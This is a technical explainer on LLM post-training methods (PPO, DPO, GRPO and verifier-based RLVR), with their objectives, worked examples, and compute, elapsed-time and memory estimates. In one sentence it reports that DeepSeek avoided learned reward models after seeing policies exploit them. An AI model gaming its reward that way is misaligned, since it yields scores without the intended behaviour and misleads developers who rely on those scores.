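# Comparing PPO, DPO, GRPO and verifier-based fine-tuning on compute, memory and sensitivity to reward error

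## The four methods and the signals they learn from

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large collection of documents. The model can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To fix this in post-training, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and then fine-tune it on feedback. A person, another model or a program judges responses, and training makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so.

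Four methods of feedback fine-tuning are common. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a general reinforcement learning algorithm, which developers typically run against a learned model of human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on stored comparisons between responses, without a separate preference model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a simplified version of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses feedback from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one. The methods differ considerably in how much compute and memory they need and in what happens when the feedback is wrong, because each does something different in a single update.

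### The models and the terms

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt such as "Three pens cost £2. How much do twelve pens cost?", where the correct answer is £8, it responds by sampling one token at a time from its own probabilities. A response generated this way during training is a *rollout*. *Online* methods keep generating new rollouts as they train, while *offline* methods learn from a fixed dataset.

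A reward model or a verifier then evaluates the rollout. A *reward model* is a language model trained on preference labels, whose last layer outputs a single score for the whole response. A *verifier* is an automatic check that compares the final answer with £8, runs a program against unit tests, or uses a judging model to reach a verdict.

The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the starting policy. Its job is to show how far training has moved the policy, and the usual measure of that distance is the *KL divergence*:

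$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the policy assigns a token probability 0.8 and the reference model assigns it 0.4, that token contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69.

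The last component is the *critic*, or value model, a second trainable language model that takes a partial response and predicts the reward of the finished one. This prediction serves as a baseline, because a score of 1.4 means little without an expected score to compare it with. The *advantage* is the actual score minus the expected one. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lambert describes the online algorithms as differing mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they keep each update small enough to be stable.

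### PPO with a reward model

Before PPO can start, somebody has to build the reward model. Labellers compare two responses to one prompt and mark the better one, which gives a *preference pair*: a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model $r_\phi$ then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

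The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model gives that label a 73% probability and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Because only the gap matters, the scores have no fixed zero, and developers have to choose one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. They also had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

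The goal of the next stage is a policy that scores well without wandering off:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Developers use this penalty partly because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data.

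The pen prompt can illustrate one update, using invented numbers. The policy generates a response that ends in £8, and the reward model scores it 1.4. The log ratios between the policy and the reference model, summed over the response's tokens, come to 2. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 and the total reward is 1.3. PPO implementations usually apply each token's share of the penalty at that token and add the reward model's score at the last token.

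The critic also makes a prediction at every position. Suppose it predicted 0.9 at the start and the response went on to earn 1.3. The first token then gets an advantage of +0.4. Suppose also that halfway through, with 0.05 of the penalty still to come, the critic predicted 1.6, but the response earned only 1.35 from there. The token at that point gets an advantage of −0.25. The critic's predictions can therefore push two tokens in the same response in opposite directions.

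That is the simplest way to compute an advantage. PPO normally uses a blend, generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\psi(x, y_{\le t}) - V_\psi(x, y_{<t})$$

$V_\psi$ is the critic's prediction, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, usually set to 1 for language models. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the calculation above, the outcome minus the prediction. With $\lambda = 0$, the outcome enters only at the last token, and the estimate at every other token is mostly the change in the critic's prediction from that token to the next. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used $\lambda = 0.95$.

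The policy update itself maximises PPO's clipped objective:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollout, so $\rho_t$ measures how much more probable the token has become since. A positive advantage pushes the ratio up and a negative one pushes it down. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more probable if its advantage is positive, or 20% less probable if its advantage is negative. In the simplest set-up, the ratio is 1 on the first pass over a batch and the clip has no effect. The clip matters when the same rollouts are used for several updates, which reduces the amount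 of generation needed.

The critic is trained alongside the policy to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. One PPO update involves four models (policy, reference model, reward model and critic), but only the policy and critic are trained.

### DPO on preference pairs

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective but removes most of the components used to optimise it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on the known result that the policy maximising this objective has a closed form.

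$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

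The reward-model loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy replacing the reward model. Here $h_\theta(y)$ is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta h_\theta(y)$ the implicit reward.

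Suppose the dataset holds two responses to the pen prompt, one that reaches £8 and one that reaches £24, with the first labelled as preferred. The policy and the reference model each compute the log probability of both responses. The loss is calculated from those four numbers, and the policy takes a gradient step. This process generates no text and uses no reward model or critic.

The DPO gradient raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. Later the log ratio of the £8 response might exceed that of the £24 response by 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is then 2 and the weight falls to 0.12. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore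 have less effect on the update. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so the preferred response can become less probable during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. DPO and PPO share an objective, but their equivalence is derived only for the ideal optimum. In practice, PPO trains on responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs.

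### GRPO with a reward model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to remove the critic, for two reasons. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the last one.

GRPO's replacement is simple. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, the reward model scores them all, and the group's average serves as the baseline:

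$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The update then maximises an objective very close to PPO's:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

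Suppose the policy answers the pen prompt several times and the scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The response that scored 1.4 gets an advantage of 1.5, and all its tokens become more probable, including those in any mistaken step that the policy later corrected. PPO's critic could in principle have singled out that step.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation discards the size of the score differences within a group and keeps only their pattern. If the scores had clustered tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.04, a response scoring 0.86 would also have received an advantage of 1.5. A group of responses with nearly equal scores therefore pushes the policy about as hard as a group with clearly better and worse responses.

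The KL penalty also moves. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward, where it enters the advantage; GRPO puts it directly in the loss, and estimates it for each token as

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

Unlike the plain log ratio, which can take either sign on a single token, this expression is never negative.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04. It also tested a reward model that scores each reasoning step. With this model, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, which restores some of the detail lost when a whole response gets a single score.

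### GRPO with a verifier

Replace the reward model with a check on the final answer and the procedure barely changes. The policy writes eight responses to the pen prompt. The verifier extracts the last number from each and compares it with 8. Three match and get a reward of 1; five do not and get 0. By hand:

$$\text{mean} = \tfrac{3}{8} = 0.375, \qquad \text{std} = \sqrt{\frac{3(0.625)^2 + 5(0.375)^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.234} \approx 0.484$$

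$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx 1.29, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

Every token in the three correct responses gets a push of 1.29 upwards, and every token in the five wrong ones a push of 0.77 downwards, before the division by response length. The two sides balance, since three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight in the standard deviation gets 1.21 and −0.72. Nothing much hangs on this.)

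Rare outcomes get large advantages, whether positive or negative. If only one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If seven are correct, the single failure gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient except any from the KL term.

Most real verifiers check more than one thing. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses groups of eight and a reward of 1 for correctness plus 0.1 for the right answer format. The format reward has little effect in groups that mix correct and wrong answers. But if all eight answers are wrong and three follow the format, those three get an advantage of 1.29 and the other five get −0.77. These are the same advantages as in a group with three correct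 answers, because the mean and standard deviation shrink by a factor of ten along with the reward.

The best-known run of this kind is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the reward was the sum of an accuracy check and a format check. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

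Work in this setting has increasingly weakened or dropped the KL penalty. R1-Zero set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift only from a recent copy of the policy. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* sets $\beta$ to zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits the term. Without the penalty, training needs no reference model, and if the verifier is answer matching, the policy is the only language model needed.

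The clip range varies just as much. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1 itself. A probability ratio cannot fall below zero, so the lower limit has no effect at this setting, and the upper limit applies only when a token has become eleven times as probable. Two runs both called GRPO may have little in common beyond the group baseline.

### Update rule and signal are separate choices

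The usual list of four methods mixes two kinds of thing. PPO, GRPO and DPO are *update rules*, which turn judgements into changes in the policy. "Verifier-based" describes the *source of the signal*, which could instead be a reward model or a dataset of labelled pairs. Developers can and do choose the update rule and the signal source largely independently.

When Lambert and colleagues coined the term RLVR, they used PPO with a critic as the update rule. Their verifier gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The prompts, about 30,000 in total, came from two mathematics datasets and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. GRPO, which many people now treat as a synonym for RLVR, was first used with a learned reward model.

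DPO can also learn from preference pairs built in different ways. To compare methods, *DeepSeekMath* sampled responses from the starting model and used a rule to pair them by whether the answer was correct. Lambert and colleagues built most of their preference data from new comparisons between their own fine-tuned model's responses and those of other models, made before DPO training began. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) sampled the pairs from the policy itself. The same paper also runs PPO and GRPO with the same reward model, a rare case in which the update rule changes while the signal stays the same.

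| Update rule | Source of the signal | Responses it trains on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model | Fresh rollouts | Ouyang and colleagues |
| PPO | Verifier | Fresh rollouts | Lambert and colleagues |
| GRPO | Reward model | Fresh rollouts | *DeepSeekMath* |
| GRPO | Verifier | Fresh rollouts | *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero |
| GRPO | Verifier and reward models | Fresh rollouts | *DeepSeek-R1*, last stage |
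| DPO | Stored human preference pairs | Fixed dataset | Rafailov and colleagues |
| DPO | Pairs that a correctness rule labels | Samples from the starting model | *DeepSeekMath*, comparison run |
| DPO | Fresh pairs that a reward model ranks | Samples from the policy | Bhaskar and colleagues |

An experiment that compares PPO using a reward model with GRPO using a verifier changes both the algorithm and the source of the reward, so a difference in the results could come from either. A comparison with DPO on stored pairs also changes how fresh the data is.

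A language model that judges answers right or wrong is hard to classify because it does a verifier's job but can make the same kinds of errors as a reward model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt et al., 2026) reserves the term "strict RLVR" for programmatic checks such as exact answers, unit tests and formal proofs, and classifies model judges under reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

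### Origins, and practice in late 2026

PPO dates from 2017 and was not originally designed for language models. InstructGPT made it the standard method for tuning them in March 2022, when labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. DPO followed in May 2023. GRPO appeared in February 2024, in a paper mostly about mathematical training data. Tülu 3 introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that November. DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with verifiers at scale in January 2025, and much of the field then adopted the same approach.

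*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the open recipes of 2024 as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. In the recipes of 2026, developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. For example, the DeepSeek-V4 model card says that DeepSeek trains an expert for each domain with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then combines the experts by on-policy distillation. During distillation, the final model writes its own rollouts, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of the experts. The experts' probabilities are therefore another source of signal, in addition to pairs, reward models and verifiers.

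In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) lists Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the other users of this approach. Lambert also reproduces an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning take 55% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, up from 5% in early 2024. The closed laboratories publish little about which update rule they use in these pipelines, so it is harder to establish.

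The older methods are still used. Besta and colleagues report that recent reasoning systems often use GRPO-style training, largely because it saves memory, but they also cite VAPO, a reasoning system that kept the critic and improved its training. For training on human preferences rather than checkable answers, Lambert's lecture still lists DPO, PPO and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best-scoring of several responses, as standard options.

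## Estimating the compute for one update

All four methods run tokens through similar transformers, so most of the difference in their compute comes from how many models process each token and how many of those models train on it. Besta and colleagues use two measures. *Work* is the total number of arithmetic operations. *Depth* is the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence, which sets a minimum on elapsed time however many GPUs are available. They count both for generation, in which the policy produces rollouts; assessment, or scoring, in which the other models process those rollouts; and training, which updates the weights.

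### Operations per token

A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, because each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, requires about twice as many, so a full training pass takes about $6N$ operations per token. Generating a token also takes about $2N$ operations, as long as the software caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them.

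The fuller expression that Besta and colleagues derive for a forward pass shows where the rule of thumb fails:

$$C_f = \underbrace{2L\,(4d^2 + 2d\,d_{\text{ff}}) + 2Vd}_{\approx\, 2N} \;+\; \underbrace{2L\,(S+T)\,d}_{\text{attention}}$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the model width, $d_{\text{ff}}$ the width of the feed-forward blocks and $V$ the vocabulary size. $S$ and $T$ are the lengths of the prompt and the response. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the attention term adds about 4% at 2,000 tokens but about 60% at 32,000, so the rule underestimates the compute needed for long reasoning. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ is the number of active parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters and calculates its training operations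 from the 23.4 billion active ones.

This example uses a 7-billion-parameter policy and a batch of 512 responses, eight for each of 64 prompts. Each response is 2,000 tokens long including its prompt, so the batch contains 1.02 million tokens. The reward model and the critic are each as large as the policy, and training makes one pass over the batch. For DPO, the 512 responses are 256 stored pairs.

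| Operations per token | PPO, reward model | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, cheap verifier | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2N | 2N | 2N | none |
| Reference model | 2N | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Reward model | 2N | 2N | none | none |
| Critic's predictions | 2N | none | none | none |
| Training the policy | 6N | 6N | 6N | 6N |
| Training the critic | 6N | none | none | none |
| **Total** | **20N** | **12N** | **10N** | **8N** |
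| Whole batch, in units of 10¹⁷ | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

(The stage-by-stage table in Besta and colleagues lists DPO's forward pass through the policy under both scoring and training, which would make 10N. One pass serves both purposes, and their summary formula counts it once.)

The critic accounts for 8N of PPO's 20N operations per token, including 6N for training. The reference model adds 2N in every column. GRPO runs that set the KL coefficient to zero can drop the reference model. If their verifier also takes little compute, they need 8N per token, the same as DPO, so online training does not necessarily require more operations than offline training.

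Some real systems use more compute than this count includes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that its long-context reinforcement learning discards all the intermediate results of the forward pass to save memory and recomputes them during the backward pass. This adds another forward pass, so training the policy takes 8N instead of 6N. Generation and training also usually run on different software, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Developers can recompute the rollout's probabilities in the training software so that both probabilities in the clipped objective's ratio come from the same software, which adds another 2N.

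### Passes, critic size and group size

With $N_R$ for the size of the reward model, $N_V$ for the size of the critic and $k$ for the number of passes over each batch, the PPO count becomes

$$\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{token}} \approx \underbrace{2N}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{2N + 2N_R + 2N_V}_{\text{scoring}} + \underbrace{6k\,(N + N_V)}_{\text{training}}$$

GRPO is the same with $N_V = 0$, and a cheap verifier makes $N_R = 0$ as well.

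Extra passes multiply only the training term. With four passes, PPO needs 56N per token, GRPO with a reward model needs 30N, and GRPO with a verifier that takes little compute needs 28N. Each extra pass also trains PPO's critic again, so PPO goes from needing 1.67 times as much compute as GRPO with a reward model to 1.87 times as much. Four passes of DPO need 26N, because the reference model and dataset don't change and the reference probabilities need computing only once.

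The critic can be smaller than the policy. Using a 1-billion-parameter critic with the 7-billion-parameter policy reduces PPO's compute from 20N to about 13N with one pass, close to GRPO's 12N. Most of GRPO's compute savings over PPO therefore depend on the assumption that the critic is as large as the policy.

Going from eight responses per prompt to sixteen doubles the compute for the whole update, because the number of tokens doubles while the compute per token stays the same. PPO can learn from a single response to each prompt. With one response for each of the 64 prompts, it would need about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations, a fifth of what GRPO with a reward model needs for its groups of eight. GRPO uses less compute per response than PPO but, with groups of two or more, uses more per prompt than PPO does with one response. Which method needs less compute can therefore depend on whether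 the comparison fixes the number of responses or the number of prompts.

GRPO also wastes compute when every response in a group earns the same reward, because the policy generates the whole group but the advantages are all zero. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and discards these groups, so that every update has a full batch of groups with differing rewards. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured generation at 104 seconds per step under GRPO and 192 under DAPO. Their own method trains a small language model to predict how often the policy will solve each prompt, and skips prompts predicted to be too easy or too hard before generating any responses to them. A full step took 126 seconds with their method, 122 with GRPO and 212 with DAPO.

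### From operations to elapsed time

Dividing the number of operations by the speed of the hardware gives a first estimate of GPU time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the peak of its NVIDIA GPUs at 2,250 trillion operations a second, and its pretraining run used 21% of that in steady operation. At that rate, training the 7-billion-parameter policy on the example batch takes about 90 GPU-seconds, or 11 seconds on eight GPUs. Utilisation fell to 13.7% and 7.7% in later stages of Beam's training, which used longer sequences.

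The same sum badly underestimates how long generation takes. A model processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel when scoring it or training on it, but the policy needs 1,500 sequential forward passes to write a response of 1,500 tokens, because each token depends on the ones before it. In the notation of Besta and colleagues, the depth of generation is the depth of one forward pass multiplied by the response length. No other stage has that factor, and neither does DPO's update. Each pass must also read the model's weights from memory to produce just one token per response, so the GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle unless it is working on many responses at once.

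In the example, generation accounts for 10% of operations in PPO and 20% in GRPO with a low-compute verifier. Its share of the time is several times larger. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of each step. They measured 49% on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), the share ranged from 64% to 82% and rose with the maximum response length. The GRPO run that Zhao and colleagues timed spent 85% of each step on generation. These figures come from different models, hardware and software, so the differences between them are weak evidence about any one cause, but where researchers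 varied response length, longer responses raised the share.

The longest response matters as well as the average length, because a synchronous system cannot start training until every response is complete. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes one such run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which half the responses finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the whole batch took about 88. The GPUs spent nearly two thirds of the generation stage on the last 1% of responses. Generation took 64% of the average step.

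Amdahl's law gives the effect of faster generation on the whole step. *Moebius* (2026) applies it to synchronous training: if generation takes a fraction $f$ of the step and becomes $s$ times faster, the step becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times faster. *TAILROLL* (2026) offers a check on real training. With responses capped at 16,000 tokens, generation took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step. A better way of handling the slowest responses cut generation to 1,287 seconds. The formula predicts a step of 2,476 seconds, and the measured one was 2,447.

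Removing the critic can reduce elapsed time by much less than it reduces the operation count. Suppose generation takes 70% of the time in a PPO step, and scoring and training run one after the other at the same speed per operation. The remaining 30% covers 18N operations, including 8N for the critic. Removing the critic eliminates 40% of the step's total operations but shortens the step by only about 13%.

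For DPO, the effect goes the other way. If generation takes 70% of the time in a GRPO step with a reward model, the other 10N operations take 30%, and DPO's 8N would take the equivalent of 24%. DPO needs two thirds as many operations as GRPO but finishes the same number of responses about four times as fast. If generation takes 85% of the step, DPO is about eight times as fast.

### Asynchronous generation and stale samples

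Developers can recover some of the lost time by overlapping generation and training. In an asynchronous system, one set of GPUs keeps producing rollouts while another trains on those already finished, so training doesn't have to wait for a slow response. Gholipour and colleagues list reported gains of 2.8 times the throughput for AReaL and a 10.7 times faster step for LlamaRL on a model with 405 billion parameters. The baselines differ, and the gains depend on how much time each cluster wasted beforehand. Asynchronous generation is now common in large runs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses it for nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks, mainly because of slow responses.

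The drawback is that samples can be stale, because the policy may have changed several times between generating a rollout and training on it. The probability ratio $\rho_t$ is then no longer 1 even on the first pass over the data, and the clip starts to discard tokens earlier. If the gap grows too large, the policy learns little from the rollouts, and they can destabilise training. LlamaRL therefore uses rollouts that are at most one update old, and a system called Laminar uses rollouts up to four updates old. The VCPO paper reports stable training at a lag of 128 updates with a method that lowers the learning rate as the data become staler. But according to Gholipour and colleagues, nobody has compared two such methods at the same lag, so developers cannot yet look up how much a given amount of staleness reduces quality.

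Beam's reinforcement learning run was fully asynchronous. It handled 110,000 rollouts at a time and delivered new weights to the generating GPUs in about 12 seconds. Rollouts in progress continued with the new weights, so one response could contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The cached results for its earlier tokens could still come from an older version. The run used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs to generate rollouts for every GPU that trained the policy.

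GRPO adds another wait because it cannot compute the group baseline until every response in the group has finished. DeepSeek tried starting a new prompt each time a group finished, but the system stalled on slow responses within groups. In Beam's run, version differences between rollouts in the same group were the largest source of staleness. Methods with a critic can compute an advantage from a single response. To avoid waiting for a group, some newer methods in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues return to one response per prompt and use a value model or the batch's average reward as the baseline.

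Synchronous systems can also avoid some of the waiting without using stale samples. Besta and colleagues describe passing finished responses to the scoring models while the policy is still generating the rest. Schedulers can group responses of similar predicted length, and developers can start training with a low length limit. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, the developers raised the limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. They report using about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at the full length from the start.

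Agents that use tools complicate the count further. A coding agent may read files, run commands and receive their output over dozens of turns, and the policy has to process all that text even though it didn't generate it. In Beam's run, new input tokens outnumbered generated ones for much of the time, even though the cache supplied over 94% of the input. Part of the extra work came from running asynchronously, because after each weight update the system recomputed the earlier conversation at the next turn. NVIDIA (2026), which makes software for serving rollouts, notes that several attempts at one task begin with the same prompt, which a system without a shared cache processes every time. An estimate for agents should therefore count input and output tokens separately.

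### The cost of pairs and labels

DPO's 8N per token covers the update but not generating and labeling the response pairs. If the policy generates fresh pairs and a reward model of the same size ranks them, as in the experiments of Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, generation adds 2N per token and ranking adds another 2N. The total is 12N, the same as GRPO with a reward model. Generating the pairs also adds sequential work, although it can be done before training starts and on any available hardware.

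The total also depends on how many responses the developer discards. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them all, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. For each token of response length, generation and scoring take 8 × 4N = 32N FLOPs and training takes 2 × 8N = 16N, for a total of 48N per prompt. GRPO takes 96N because it trains on all eight responses. DPO uses half as much compute because it trains on only a quarter of them.

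If ten training runs reuse the same pairs, generating the pairs adds only 0.4N per token to each run, so trying out different settings with DPO takes little compute. Online methods have to generate new rollouts for every run.

Operation counts leave out human labels, which may be the largest expense. While training Beam, Reflection collected new human judgements on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks, with five annotators labelling each pair of responses. It used the labels to calibrate the models that judged Beam's conversations, not for DPO. A reward model for PPO or GRPO also needs preference pairs, as well as its own training run, and the totals of 20N and 12N include neither.

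### When a verifier is not cheap

For answer matching, it is reasonable to leave the verifier out of the estimate. Computing the rewards took 0.4 seconds of the 122-second GRPO step that Zhao and colleagues measured, or about 0.3%.

Suppose a judging model as large as the policy reads each 2,000-token response and writes a 500-token assessment. It processes 2,500 tokens for every 2,000 in the rollout, so it adds 2.5N per rollout token, slightly more than a reward model. A judge with 70 billion parameters adds 25N, two and a half times the rest of the GRPO update. The judge also has to write its assessment one token at a time, whereas a reward model produces its score in a single pass. Reflection limited the judge's compute on some tasks by sending it only the rollouts that had already passed automatic checks. For conversation, its judge had to read two answers for every score because it compared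 each answer with a fixed alternative.

Unit tests and agent tasks need little GPU time but a lot of other computing. Each rollout runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and software. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes and used up to 883,006 virtual CPUs at a time. Those totals include evaluations and experiments as well as training, but the peak equals about 84 virtual CPUs for each GPU in the reinforcement learning run. A compute estimate that counts only GPUs omits these CPUs. Slow tests can also leave GPUs idle, for the same reason that slow responses do.

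### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

Lambert has compared the GPU-hours that developers used for reinforcement learning with those they used for pretraining the same model. For DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, reinforcement learning took 0.14 million GPU-hours and pretraining took 2.66 million, a ratio of about 5%. For Beam, in October 2026, Lambert calculated a ratio of more than 1.7 from an early announcement that pretraining had lasted "under four weeks". The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs for pretraining, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs is 7.1 million, which raises the ratio to about 2.2. The true ratio may be somewhat lower because 10,500 was the peak number of GPUs. For Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model from November 2026, the ratio is about 4, but Lambert had to estimate the number of GPUs used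 for pretraining because the company did not publish it.

GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because a GPU performs far fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training. In Beam's run, about 80% of the GPUs generated rollouts and 20% trained the policy. If training used each generated token once, the generating GPUs performed 2N operations per token and the training GPUs 6N, so each generating GPU did about a twelfth of the work of each training GPU. Reinforcement learning took 2.2 times the GPU-hours of pretraining, but only about 0.6 times the operations if the training GPUs were as efficient as in pretraining. This rough estimate omits the processing of the agents' input, which would raise the figure, and the lower efficiency of training on long sequences, which would reduce it.

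## Estimating the memory

Memory depends more on how many models are trained than on how many are used, because a model in training takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen one. PPO trains two of its four models, DPO trains one of its two, and GRPO also trains only one.

### Bytes per parameter

The standard accounting comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*. It assumes mixed-precision training with Adam, the usual optimiser, which needs five numbers for every parameter:

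- the weight in 16-bit precision, for the forward and backward passes (2 bytes)
- the gradient (2 bytes)
- a 32-bit master copy of the weight (4 bytes)
- a running average of the gradient (4 bytes)
- a running average of the squared gradient (4 bytes)

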